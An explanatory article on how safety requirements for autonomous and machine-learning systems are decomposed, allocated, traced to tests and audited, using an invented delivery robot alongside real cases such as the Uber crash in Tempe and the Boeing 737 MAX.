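# How safety requirements for AI systems are divided, traced to tests and audited

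## Safety requirements, safety cases and what an auditor has to decide

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control among the industries whose standards and regulations require one. Driverless vehicles joined them on 24 June 2026, when the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems. The regulation rests on a safety-case approach (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent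 human (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The drafts relied more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management system and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, record of the Forum's March session), so someone has to read the manufacturer's argument and judge it.

Most safety cases divide a broad requirement into narrower ones that can be tested. No single test can show that a car is safe, so engineers set requirements for its parts and test those. The parts can all pass their tests even if the narrower requirements are not enough to make the car safe.

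### From a hazard to a test

An invented delivery robot carries meals along the pavements of one town and must not strike pedestrians. *Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury to people or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Here the hazard is a heavy machine moving among people on foot. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people come near the hazard, how often something goes wrong, and how well people can avoid or limit the harm when it does. The same robot therefore poses a greater risk outside a school at closing time than on an empty street, and a greater risk to someone who cannot see it coming.

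The same guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of their society. ISO/IEC call it a misunderstanding to read "safe" as protected from all hazards. An engineer who follows this definition has to state how much risk remains.

The example is plausible. KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports a lawsuit by a parking attendant who alleges that a delivery robot knocked her to the ground in 2023. No court finding supports the allegation, but it describes the event that the invented robot's engineers want to prevent.

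A safety requirement states what a system or component must or must not do to keep a hazard's risk acceptable. The engineers' requirement for the whole robot is that, while moving, it shall strike a pedestrian no more than once in a million kilometres (an illustrative figure, not a recommendation). The requirement applies inside the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the designers intend the system to operate. This robot's ODD is the pavements and crossings of one town, in daylight, without ice, at no more than 2.2 metres per second (about 5 miles per hour). Coco Robotics gave 5 miles per hour as the top speed of its machines in Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*.

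To meet the requirement, the robot has to notice people, work out whether it is about to hit one, and stop. Four components perform these functions. A camera takes pictures, a detector finds the pedestrians in each picture, a planner decides when to brake, and the brakes stop the wheels. The detector is a learned component, meaning its behaviour comes from a model trained on data. The component also includes the processing around the model. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, likewise count the hardware and software that run the model as part of the component.

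The engineers calculate component requirements from the functions. Suppose half a second passes between a pedestrian coming into view and the brakes beginning to act, and the brakes then slow the robot by 2 metres per second every second. At 2.2 m/s, the robot covers 1.1 m during the delay and another 1.2 m while braking (2.2² ÷ (2 × 2)), so it needs 2.3 m and 1.6 seconds to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 2.4 m in that time, so together they close a gap of 4.7 m. The engineers round this up and require the detector to report pedestrians at any distance up to 5 m. They also allot 0.1 s of the half-second delay to the camera, 0.2 s to the detector, 0.1 s to the planner and 0.1 s to the brakes.

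Replacing one requirement with several lower-level ones in this way is called decomposition, and assigning each to the component that must meet it is called allocation. Engineers derive tests from these lower-level requirements because they can test "report a pedestrian at 5 m within 0.2 s" on a bench, but not "strike nobody".

An integrity level sets how rigorously a component must be developed, according to how serious its failure would be. The robot's detector needs a higher level than the lock on its food compartment, because a detector failure may injure someone, while a lock failure would only lose someone a meal. Car makers use Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs) and aircraft makers use Design Assurance Levels (DALs). At the high DALs, the aviation software standard DO-178C requires independent review of the software. A component with a high level must meet stricter requirements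 for how it is built and checked, but the level does not show that the component works.

Engineers also distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its requirement, from validation, which checks whether the requirement was the right one. Testing whether a detector reports pedestrians at 5 m within 0.2 s, for example, is verification. For learned components, Hawkins and colleagues have developers first validate the requirements on the model against the system's needs, architecture and surroundings, and later verify the trained model against those requirements.

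A recent accident shows why verification alone is not enough. Wilkins (2026), in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*, reports that a delivery robot in Estonia entered traffic and collided with a bus. According to The Machine Record's incident database entry, *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, the robot went onto a crossing in Tallinn against a red light at about 6 pm on 26 October 2026. The bus driver braked sharply and standing passengers fell. The robot's operator, Starship Technologies, attributed the misread signal to night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals. These are early accounts, and the explanation is the operator's own. If they are right, the robot hurt up to nine people without striking a pedestrian. The invented robot could do the same and still satisfy its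 requirement. Its engineers would have to go back to the hazards, add a requirement about traffic signals, and ask whether "daylight" is a realistic limit for a robot that delivers evening meals.

### Writing the argument down

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way to draw a safety argument as a diagram. It originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club in England publishes its current definition, the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). A rectangle holds a goal, which is a claim. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which is the reasoning that connects a goal to the goals beneath it. A circle holds a solution, which is a reference to an item of evidence. Context boxes define the scope or meaning of a claim, and ovals hold justifications and assumptions. An assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported.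 Solid-headed arrows lead from a goal down to whatever supports it, and hollow-headed arrows lead to context. The arrows may not form a loop, so no goal can support itself.

Written as an indented list, the robot's argument runs as follows.

- Goal 1: The robot strikes a pedestrian no more than once in a million kilometres.
  - Context: The ODD (pavements and crossings of one town, daylight, no ice, at most 2.2 m/s).
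  - Strategy: Argue over each component between the pedestrian and the wheels.
    - Assumption: Pedestrians approach at 1.5 m/s or less and come into view at least 5 m away.
    - Goal 2: The camera delivers a usable picture of the path ahead every 0.1 s.
      - Solution: Report of timing and image-quality tests.
    - Goal 3: The detector reports pedestrians up to 5 m away within 0.2 s.
      - Solution: Results on 20,000 labelled pictures that the developers kept out of training.
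    - Goal 4: The planner orders full braking within 0.1 s of a report that someone is in the way.
      - Solution: Simulation log and code review.
    - Goal 5: The brakes act within 0.1 s and slow the robot by at least 2 m/s every second.
      - Solution: Report of 200 measured stops on dry and wet paving.

By placing Goals 2 to 5 under Goal 1, the author asserts that the truth of those four is sufficient to establish Goal 1. By placing a solution under a goal, the author asserts that the evidence is sufficient to establish that goal. Context and assumptions apply to everything beneath them, so the word "daylight" near the top also limits what the detector's test results have to cover. SCSC state that GSN only documents what an author asserts, and that using it does not establish the truth of the argument. The diagram helps readers identify specific weaknesses. For example, they may notice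 that Goal 1 contains a rate and Goals 2 to 5 do not. A fuller version would say how often each component may fail.

Another common fault is what SCSC's guidance calls a "leap of faith", where the gap between a goal and its support is too large for a reader to follow. In SCSC's example, the claim that a whole machine is acceptably safe rests directly on a safety cage around its drive belts. To fix this, the safety case needs to argue that each identified hazard is dealt with, list trapping an operator's hands as one of those hazards, and then present the cage as the answer to that one. The equivalent mistake for the robot would be to support Goal 1 only with "the robot has good brakes".

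The other common notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), comes from the London consultancy Adelard. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines a claim as a statement that a reader can assess as true or false, an argument as a description of the approach that supports the claim, and evidence as a reference to the supporting material. In the robot's list, goals become claims, the strategy becomes an argument and solutions become evidence. Authors may omit the argument when the connection is obvious to the intended audience. Regulators have adopted the same terms. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft UN driving rules required manufacturers to submit a safety case made of claims, arguments and supporting evidence.

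Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report that Adelard wrote for the British defence laboratory Dstl, start from the observation that a claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague for evidence to support or refute. Authors must develop it into sub-claims until evidence can settle each one. The report allows five kinds of step, called blocks, and the robot can illustrate all of them:

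- Concretion gives part of a claim a more precise definition, as when "safe" becomes "strikes a pedestrian no more than once in a million kilometres".
- Decomposition divides a claim, here among four components.
- Calculation or proof works out a value, such as the 2.3 m that the robot needs to stop.
- Substitution moves a claim from one object to an equivalent one. The engineers might measure the brakes of a prototype and claim the result for the robots they sell.
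- Evidence incorporation attaches a test report to the claim that it supports directly.

Each block can include a side claim that justifies the step. For the decomposition, the side claim might be that no other component lies between the pedestrian and the wheels, and that 5 m leaves enough room to stop. This is the robot's satisfaction argument, the stated reason why the lower-level requirements, with their assumptions, guarantee the higher one. GSN and CAE put this reason in different places. In GSN, a strategy should only describe the reasoning, and SCSC warn against hiding claims inside strategies because nothing further down can then support them. A CAE side claim needs support like any other claim, which makes its absence easier to notice. Bloomfield and colleagues still often omit side claims from their own templates for brevity, though they say a real application would need them in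 detail.

### The auditor's two questions

An auditor is anyone independent of the developers who examines the safety case and its evidence. Some standards use the term "assessor" instead. The auditor has to answer two questions, whatever notation the safety case uses.

1. If every component met its requirement, would the system be safe?
2. Is there evidence that each one does?

The auditor has to check the division of the safety requirement separately from the test reports, because either can be wrong when the other is right. Suppose that all four test reports are flawless, and a child runs towards the robot at 3 m/s. In the 1.6 seconds that the robot needs to stop, the child covers 4.8 m and the robot 2.3 m, so the detector would have to report the child at 7.1 m to prevent a collision. It reports at 5 m, as its requirement demands, and the robot hits the child. Every component met its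 requirement, but the assumption about walking speed was wrong, and more testing of the detector at 5 m would never reveal that. In the opposite case, the division may be sound while the brake report covers only dry paving. The auditor finds this by following the trace link, the recorded connection between a requirement and the test meant to verify it, and reading the report it leads to.

SCSC's procedure for reviewing arguments puts both questions last. The reviewer first has to understand the argument, then check its structure for circular reasoning and unsupported claims, then ask for any missing explanation. The final steps are to ask whether the premises, taken together, are strong enough for the conclusion, and whether the evidence exists and supports the claims as presented. The early steps can take much of the effort, since reviewers too often have to dig through documents to find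 out what the argument is. *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* (2022), a NASA publication, lists easier critical review and explicit traceability between claims and evidence among the motives for structured arguments. Even when the argument is clear, the premises rarely prove the conclusion. SCSC describes assurance arguments as generally inductive, so true premises make the conclusion probable but leave some doubt for the auditor to weigh.

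Learning from data makes both questions harder to answer. An auditor can read the planner's code, find the rule for braking and compare it with the requirement. The detector contains no such rule for what counts as a pedestrian because, as Paterson and colleagues explain, machine learning typically replaces a detailed specification with a representative set of examples. The first question depends on the detector's category of pedestrian matching the one in the requirement, and the auditor has to judge from the examples whether that category includes a person in a wheelchair or a child behind an umbrella. The second question is harder because, as Paterson and colleagues note, nobody can assemble a complete set of possible inputs for a vision system in the open world. A single frame of high-definition video holds over six million values. The 20,000 pictures in the robot's safety case are a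 sample, and good results on them support Goal 3 only to the extent that the pictures resemble the town's pavements.

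## When lower-level requirements are enough to guarantee a higher one

The auditor's first question is whether the system would be safe if every component met its requirement. A standard test for this comes from *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), by the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. Zave later summed up the paper's view of the environment in which a machine works by saying that, for requirements, "it is the only thing".

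Zave and Jackson distinguish three kinds of statement, which University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary for students, takes from their paper. A requirement expresses what the customer wants to be true in the world. A domain assumption describes how the world is, with or without the machine. A specification describes something that engineers can build directly and that helps to satisfy the requirement. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the condition that connects them in one line:

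E, S ⊢ R

E stands for the assumptions about the environment, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from E and S with no further knowledge of the environment. If deriving R takes another fact about pavements, the engineers have to write it into E, however obvious it seems.

This is the strict form of a satisfaction argument. In *From Worlds to Machines*, the requirements researcher van Lamsweerde adds that the statements must be consistent with one another, because contradictory premises entail any requirement and would make the test worthless. Engineers can also chain these arguments, using a requirement established at one level as a premise at the level above.

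Some requirements fail the test whatever the software does. In Jackson's example, a customer wants a lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. An ordinary lift cannot tell who pressed which button, so no program can satisfy the requirement until someone changes the lift.

### A braking argument with one false line

Part of the delivery robot's argument fits on three lines.

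- Requirement: The robot stops before it touches a pedestrian who is walking towards it.
- Specification: The brakes begin to act within 0.5 s of a pedestrian coming within 5 m.
- Assumption: Pedestrians walk at 1.5 m/s or less, and the paving grips well enough for the robot to slow by 2 m/s every second.

At the robot's top speed of 2.2 m/s, it and the pedestrian together cover 4.7 m before the robot stops, so the requirement follows. Now suppose that wet leaves halve the grip. The robot's operational design domain excludes ice but not leaves, so the requirement still applies. The robot now takes 2.7 s to stop and travels 3.5 m, while the pedestrian walks 4.1 m. Together they cover 7.6 m, but only 5 m was available. The robot hits the pedestrian even though its brakes acted on time, as specified.

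The engineers could repair the argument by limiting the robot to 1.5 m/s on wet leaves, which reduces the gap to 4.9 m. They would then need a way for the robot to detect wet leaves.

Van Lamsweerde's example is a car that releases its handbrake automatically when the driver wants to set off. The software infers the driver's intention from rising engine speed. The air conditioner also raises engine speed, so on a hot day the handbrake could release when nobody intends to drive.

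A false assumption of this kind contributed to a 1993 plane crash in Warsaw, described in the textbook chapter *Gathering Requirements*. The software of Lufthansa Flight 2904 was meant to block the thrust reversers, which slow a plane after landing, while the plane was in the air. It treated the plane as landed if each landing gear carried at least 6.3 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. Wind kept the weight off one landing gear and the wheels slid on water, so for several seconds neither condition held. The software blocked the reversers as specified, and the plane overran the runway. The chapter describes incorrect assumptions as a more pressing safety problem than coding mistakes, although most testing effort goes into finding coding mistakes.

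Different assumptions need different kinds of support. Physics can support an assumption about stopping distance, while an assumption about how fast people walk needs observation. Van Lamsweerde treats assumptions about what people will do as a separate category, "expectations", because someone may have to write procedures or train staff to make them true. He also recommends obstacle analysis, in which engineers negate an assumption and look for conditions that would make the negation true. For the assumption "the paving grips", those conditions would include leaves, spilled oil and fresh paint.

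A true assumption can later become false. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) criticises the classical proof for assuming a perfect specification and unchanging knowledge of the domain. The criticism applies to any proof that engineers complete at the design stage and never revisit. If the town repaves its high street with smoother stone, the engineers have to check the grip again and follow the argument to every specification that relied on the old assumption about grip.

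### Refinement, decomposition and derived requirements

Engineers produce lower-level requirements in three ways, and each calls for a different justification.

Refinement makes a requirement more precise. "Pedestrian" might become "any person on foot, in a wheelchair or on a child's scooter". The engineers have to justify that the precise version still covers everything the original was meant to cover. Bloomfield and colleagues put this in a side claim, supported by showing that the new requirements are well-defined, complete and valid. (Van Lamsweerde and others use "refinement" more broadly, to include splitting.)

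A decomposition is justified when the lower-level requirements and the assumptions together entail the higher-level one. Van Lamsweerde and a colleague catalogued common ways to split a requirement, such as by cases or by successive milestones, and proved each pattern correct once so that others could reuse it. These proofs cover only the logic, so engineers who divide the robot's work into "dry paving" and "wet paving" still have to show that the town has no other kind of paving.

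A derived requirement comes from a design decision rather than directly from a higher-level requirement. Suppose the detector sometimes mistakes a shadow for a person, so the robot keeps stopping unnecessarily. The engineers then require the planner to wait for a second report, one camera frame later, before it brakes. This wait does not follow from the requirement "Strike nobody." During the extra 0.1 s, the robot and pedestrian close another 0.37 m, for a total of 5.08 m instead of 4.71 m. The detector reports at 5 m, so the lower-level requirements no longer guarantee that the robot will strike nobody.

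A derived requirement needs a justification that it does not compromise the safety requirements it did not come from. An auditor who starts from the top-level requirement and follows the links downwards may never reach the derived requirement. To address this in aviation, DO-178C requires developers to pass derived requirements to the people who assess the safety of the whole system.

### Finding the requirements with fault trees and STPA

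The condition E, S ⊢ R lets engineers check a set of requirements but does not tell them which to write. For that they use hazard analysis. Fault tree analysis starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. The analyst joins causes with an OR gate if any one of them is enough, and with an AND gate if all of them have to occur. A small tree for the robot looks like this:

- The robot strikes a pedestrian ahead of it (AND)
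  - The pedestrian does not step aside
  - The robot does not stop in time (OR)
    - The camera delivers no usable picture
    - The detector misses the pedestrian
    - The planner does not order braking
    - The brakes fail

The analyst uses the tree to find the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that cause the top event. This tree has four, and each pairs one component failure with a pedestrian who does not step aside. They show that no component has a backup, so after any single component failure, only the pedestrian stepping aside can prevent the top event. Each failure in the tree leads to a requirement to prevent it or make it rare.

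In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) first run a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a systematic search for hazards, and then use fault trees to break the system's safety target down to the functions of its learned components. They call this combination the most practical method for now and warn against expecting a definitive answer while the technology is changing so fast.

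In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, the analyst diagrams which parts of the system control which others, lists the commands each controller can give, and asks when each command would be unsafe. A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller may fail to give it, give it in the wrong situation, give it at the wrong time, or end it too soon or too late. The table applies this analysis to the planner's command to brake.

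| How the order becomes unsafe | Situation | Requirement that follows |
|---|---|---|
| The planner does not give it | A pedestrian is within 5 m | Order full braking within 0.1 s of a report |
| The planner gives it in the wrong place | The robot is halfway across a road and a car is coming | Enter a crossing only if there is time to clear it |
| The planner gives it too late | The planner is waiting for a second report | Count the wait as part of the half-second delay |
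| The planner ends it too soon | The pedestrian passes behind a lamp post | Keep braking until the wheels stop |

In the lamp-post case, the detector correctly reports that nobody is visible, so the planner releases the brakes. The robot rolls into a person who steps out from behind the post. No component has failed, so the tree above has no entry for this event. A careful analyst could add one, since a fault tree can include events other than failures, but working back from broken parts doesn't prompt the analyst to think of it. The crossing case would need a separate tree because the harm in it comes from a car.

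STPA also has gaps. The table does not show that every component lacks a backup, and STPA does not calculate how often the robot will hit someone. Both methods depend on the analyst's model of the system, so if the diagram leaves out the remote operator who can restart the robot, neither will produce a requirement for that operator.

### How much justification each step needs

*Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* (SACE), a method from the University of York, requires engineers to give an explicit justification each time they divide requirements. Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) describe the method's eight stages in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*. In the first three, the developers define the operating context, the hazardous scenarios and a concept of safe operation, which includes the safety requirements for the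 system. In the fourth, they use those requirements to derive requirements for each lower level of the design. At each level, they must trace the new requirements to those above and also explain why the new ones are adequate to preserve the intent of the originals.

For the robot, a link would record that "report pedestrians at 5 m" comes from "strike nobody". The justification would be the stopping calculation, with its assumptions about walking speed and grip. An auditor can check that calculation, but without it could confirm only that the link exists.

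SACE goes down only to the component level, and its companion method, AMLAS, covers learned components. Shahbeigi and Hawkins find that neither gives detailed criteria for assessing the safety requirements of a learned component. A developer who follows both knows that they must provide a justification, but has little guidance on how good it must be.

Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby described in 2020, sets a stricter standard for the steps between claims. Those steps should be deductive wherever possible, so that if the sub-claims and the side claim are true, the claim above them must be true. Inductive steps belong at the bottom, where test results support a claim. Bloomfield and colleagues base their templates on this approach.

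Meeting the robot's four component goals makes it plausible, but not certain, that the robot will not hit anyone. The argument becomes deductive when the engineers add the claim that a collision can happen only if one of those goals is not met.

The objection is that the argument is still inductive. The new side claim is a sweeping statement about the world, and the evidence for it is that some analysts looked for other causes and found none. The doubt is now about the side claim instead of the step from the lower-level requirements to the higher one. Adding the side claim is still worthwhile, because the engineers have to state in one sentence that they have missed nothing, and an auditor can use the lamp post to challenge that sentence. Bloomfield and colleagues record such challenges as defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a claim if they were true. A defeater can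 be a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a collision during trials, or a reason to distrust its support, such as an analysis that nobody repeated in autumn.

Strict deduction also has practical limits. *Requirements Satisfiability with In-Context Learning* (2024) points out that some requirements are difficult to express in logic, and that translation into logic can remove the detail that explains why a requirement holds. It cites Haley and colleagues, who supplement the formal argument with an "inner argument" in ordinary language. Van Lamsweerde writes that satisfaction arguments become much more complicated for probabilistic requirements, and that little support is available. The robot's top-level goal has this difficulty because it includes a rate. For such requirements, engineers also need numerical risk budgets for the components.

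### The missing requirement in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit by street lights, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

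The car had room to stop. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* quotes the investigators' finding that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. At 45 miles per hour, the speed Streetsblog (2019) gives, a car covers about 110 m in that time, and hard braking on a dry road would stop it in roughly 30 m. The system tracked her until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. KQED quotes an earlier NTSB statement that all aspects of the self-driving system were operating normally, with no fault messages.

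The missing requirement was to recognise and react to people who cross away from a crosswalk. Fortune (2019) reports, from the investigators' documents, that Uber had not programmed the car to do so. In the three-line form, a reconstruction of the design's logic would be:

- Requirement: The car does not strike pedestrians.
- Specification: The car recognises pedestrians at crosswalks and brakes for them.
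- Assumption: Pedestrians cross only at crosswalks.

Checking the existing links would probably not have revealed the gap, because a requirement that nobody wrote has no link to check. An auditor could have found that every written requirement had a test and that every test passed. To find the gap, the auditor would have had to work upwards and ask whether the specification was enough to protect pedestrians. To justify a yes, someone would have had to write down the assumption about crosswalks, which is obviously false. Shahbeigi and Hawkins also cite the crash as a notable failure of safety requirements.

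The design contained a dangerous derived requirement as well. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes "action suppression", which held back planned braking for one second while the system alerted the human driver. Uber's engineers had added it to prevent extreme manoeuvres after false alarms. This delay was similar to the invented robot's wait for a second report, but it was ten times as long and the car was travelling nine times as fast.

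Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking and relied on the operator to intervene. That she would do so is what van Lamsweerde calls an expectation, and it was false that night because she was looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks among the contributing factors. The missing requirement was therefore one of several causes. An attentive operator would have compensated for it, but the requirements would still have been incomplete.

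Developers can search for such gaps before they cause an accident. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) treat each failure of a learned system as a counterexample to the Zave-Jackson condition. They run a braking system with a learned pedestrian detector in a driving simulator, where a program varies the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction. The car fails to brake properly in some scenes with children, people crossing from left to right, or bad weather. The researchers discard failures from scenes outside the system's intended conditions. To address the rest, developers can change the system, revise the requirement, or state the limits of the system's operating conditions more exactly.

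The search covers only the features built into the scene generator, and Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim that it is complete. If Uber's engineers had generated pedestrians only at crosswalks, they could have run a million scenes without reproducing Herzberg's crash. They also could not have solved the problem by declaring jaywalking outside the operating conditions, because the car could not keep jaywalkers off the road.

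### Leveson's objection

Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety is a property of the whole system and arises from how its components interact, so she doubts that engineers can achieve it by making each component reliable. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Most likely, the landing legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, which was normal for them. The software's designers had been told that this signal meant touchdown, so the software probably shut off the engines while the lander was still in the air. The legs and the software both worked as their engineers expected, and making either more reliable would not have helped.

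This invalidates any safety case that only adds up the reliability of the parts. It is less of a problem for decomposition in general, because engineers can allocate rules about interactions too. They could have required the lander's software to discard any leg signal from before the final descent, just as they can require the robot's planner to keep braking until the wheels stop. Leveson's own method, STPA, also allocates such rules, since the analyst turns each unsafe order into a constraint and assigns it to a controller.

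The reply works only for interactions that someone has noticed, and some constraints are hard to assign to one component. The robot's planner can keep braking without help, but clearing a crossing in time depends on the detector's view of the traffic, the planner's estimate of the distance and the motor's power on a slope. Engineers can make the planner responsible for that requirement, but they have to test the three components together.

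## Assigning requirements to components, monitors and people

Once engineers have a sufficient set of lower-level requirements, they must allocate each one to a component, a monitor or a person. The allocation determines who must produce evidence that the requirement is met and, where several parts share a requirement, how much each is allowed to contribute to a failure.

The wildfire-alert system ACTIONS is a published example. Small satellites photograph the ground, use an onboard neural network to look for fires, and send short text alerts to a ground station. In *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection*, Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2023) describe the network's safety case, which they call the first fully developed one for a machine-learned component. Four requirements came from two hazards: emergency services might miss a fire, or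 might go to one that does not exist.

| Requirement for the whole service | What has to meet it | Limit on the learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Locate a fire within 200 m of its true position | The learned component and the rest of the system | Mark no point 6 pixels (180 m) or more outside the real fire |
| Inform emergency services within 3 hours of a fire starting | The satellites and communication links | None |
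| Identify 95% of the active fires that the satellites photograph | The learned component and the rest of the system | Identify 95% of real fires |
| Raise no more false alerts than the existing service, which averages 52 a month | The learned component and the rest of the system | Raise no more than 52 false alerts a month |

Hawkins and colleagues assign the three-hour limit to the satellites because it depends mainly on how often one passes overhead and how long an alert takes to reach the ground. The network has to process an image every five seconds, which is less than 0.05% of three hours, so leaving out its processing time makes little difference. The four requirements would be the same if the satellites used conventional software, since engineers allocate what a component must do before they consider how it will do it.

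The other three requirements are harder to divide. The limit of 180 m leaves a total of 20 m for all other sources of error, such as a wrong estimate of where the satellite is pointing. There is no margin for missed fires, because the network alone is allowed to miss the whole 5%. If the communication link lost one alert in a hundred, the service would report only 94% of fires (0.95 × 0.99), even though the network had met its requirement.

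The limit on false alerts is also ambiguous. Eight satellites carry identical equipment, so if each copy of the network may raise 52 false alerts, the service could raise 416. The figure of 52 is the existing service's monthly average for the whole United States, while the safety case covers only deployment over Oregon. The safety case for the whole service, which Hawkins and colleagues do not cover, would have to resolve these points.

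### Dividing a tolerable failure rate

A risk budget is the share of the tolerable system failure rate that a component is allowed to use. The delivery robot's limit is one pedestrian struck per million kilometres. At its top speed of 2.2 m/s it covers 7.9 km in an hour, so the limit is about 8 people struck per million hours of driving. If a pedestrian is in its way four times an hour and steps aside three times out of four, the robot has to stop for someone once an hour, and it can fail to stop on at most about 8 in a million of those occasions.

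The engineers add these figures to the fault tree for the robot:

- The robot strikes a pedestrian: 8 times in a million hours (AND)
  - A pedestrian is in the way and does not step aside: once an hour
  - The robot does not stop in time: 8 in a million occasions (OR)
    - The camera delivers no usable picture: 1 in a million
    - The detector misses the pedestrian: 5 in a million
    - The planner does not order braking: 1 in a million
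    - The brakes fail: 1 in a million

The engineers chose this split, giving the detector the largest share of the allowed failures because they expected it to be the hardest component to improve. If the brake supplier can promise no better than 3 failures in a million, another component's allowance has to fall by 2 in a million.

The engineers can add the four shares under the OR gate even if the failures are related. When two components fail on the same occasion, the sum counts that occasion twice and so overstates the risk.

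Multiplying probabilities under the AND gate is correct only if the events are independent. The tree multiplies the chance that a pedestrian does not step aside by the chance that the robot does not stop. Suppose the detector mostly misses people in wheelchairs, who may also find it harder to move aside. In the extreme case, none of the people it misses can step aside. The detector then causes 20 strikes in a million hours instead of 5, and 20 is more than twice the budget for the whole robot.

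Suppose the best detector the engineers can build misses one pedestrian in 10,000, or 100 in a million, which is 20 times its budget. They could make the robot slower, restrict where it operates, or assign part of the requirement to something else.

### Moving a requirement to a monitor

A runtime monitor watches a component, or the situation around it, while the system operates, and intervenes when it detects danger. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, describe this as one of the most popular measures in functional safety. The monitor sits outside the learned component and either stops that component or substitutes a safe output. Engineers develop the monitor to the integrity level that the learned component would otherwise have needed, and can then treat the learned component as unrelated to safety. This approach is attractive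 because engineers can specify and inspect a conventional monitor in the way the standards expect, which Morikawa and Matsubara believe is not directly possible for a learned component.

The robot's engineers might add a laser scanner that triggers full braking whenever any object is too close. The scanner's software can use a simple distance rule because it does not have to recognise pedestrians.

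The engineers have to work out what the scanner must detect, and how early. If it stops the robot for every object within 5 m, the robot will stop for lamp posts and shop fronts and may never deliver a meal. Suppose they reduce the range to 2.5 m and the robot still takes half a second to begin braking. The robot needs 2.3 m to stop, so the shorter range is enough to protect a person standing still. But if someone is walking towards the robot, the two close 4.7 m before it stops, so the scanner would detect that person too late. To protect them with the shorter range, the engineers would have to limit the robot to 1.1 m/s, half its top speed.

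The scanner's misses also count against the budget. The detector misses 100 pedestrians in a million and the budget allows 5, so the scanner may miss at most one in 20 of the pedestrians the detector misses. Testing the scanner on ordinary pedestrians would not show whether it meets this limit. It might miss one pedestrian in 100 overall but one in five of those the detector misses, for instance because a black coat is hard to see in a photograph and also absorbs laser light. The robot would then miss 20 pedestrians in a million.

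Treating the detector as unrelated to safety is a problem because the figure of one in 20 depends on the detector finding 9,999 pedestrians out of 10,000. The engineers therefore need evidence that it does. If they exempt the detector, the scanner alone must miss no more than 5 pedestrians in a million. An auditor should check that the safety case does not count the detector's performance in the budget while exempting the detector from safety requirements.

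Morikawa and Matsubara also require the monitor to be sufficiently independent of the learned component. Engineers have to look for common-cause failures, in which one event disables both, and for cascading failures, in which the failure of one disables the other. If the scanner and the camera share a power supply, a blown fuse disables both. If the detector's software can overload the processor that runs the scanner's rule, a fault in the detector can spread to its monitor.

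Finally, the monitor needs a safe action to take. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out that the car industry's functional safety standard tacitly assumes that a vehicle reaches a safe state once a faulty function switches off. This is not true of a vehicle without a driver, which must keep operating after a fault. The robot can usually stop safely on a pavement, but if the scanner stops it halfway across a road, something or someone has to get it to the other side.

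### Requirements that people have to meet

Engineers often assign that last step to a person. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, which killed 346 people, show what can go wrong. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor reading indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS.

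NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing assessed the hazard of MCAS activating when it should not. Boeing classified the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would notice the movement, correct it at once and follow a memorised procedure to switch off the electric trim. This classification determined the safety requirements for the equipment, so Boeing had in effect assigned the recovery to the pilots and decided how rigorous the rest of the design had to be on the assumption that they would succeed.

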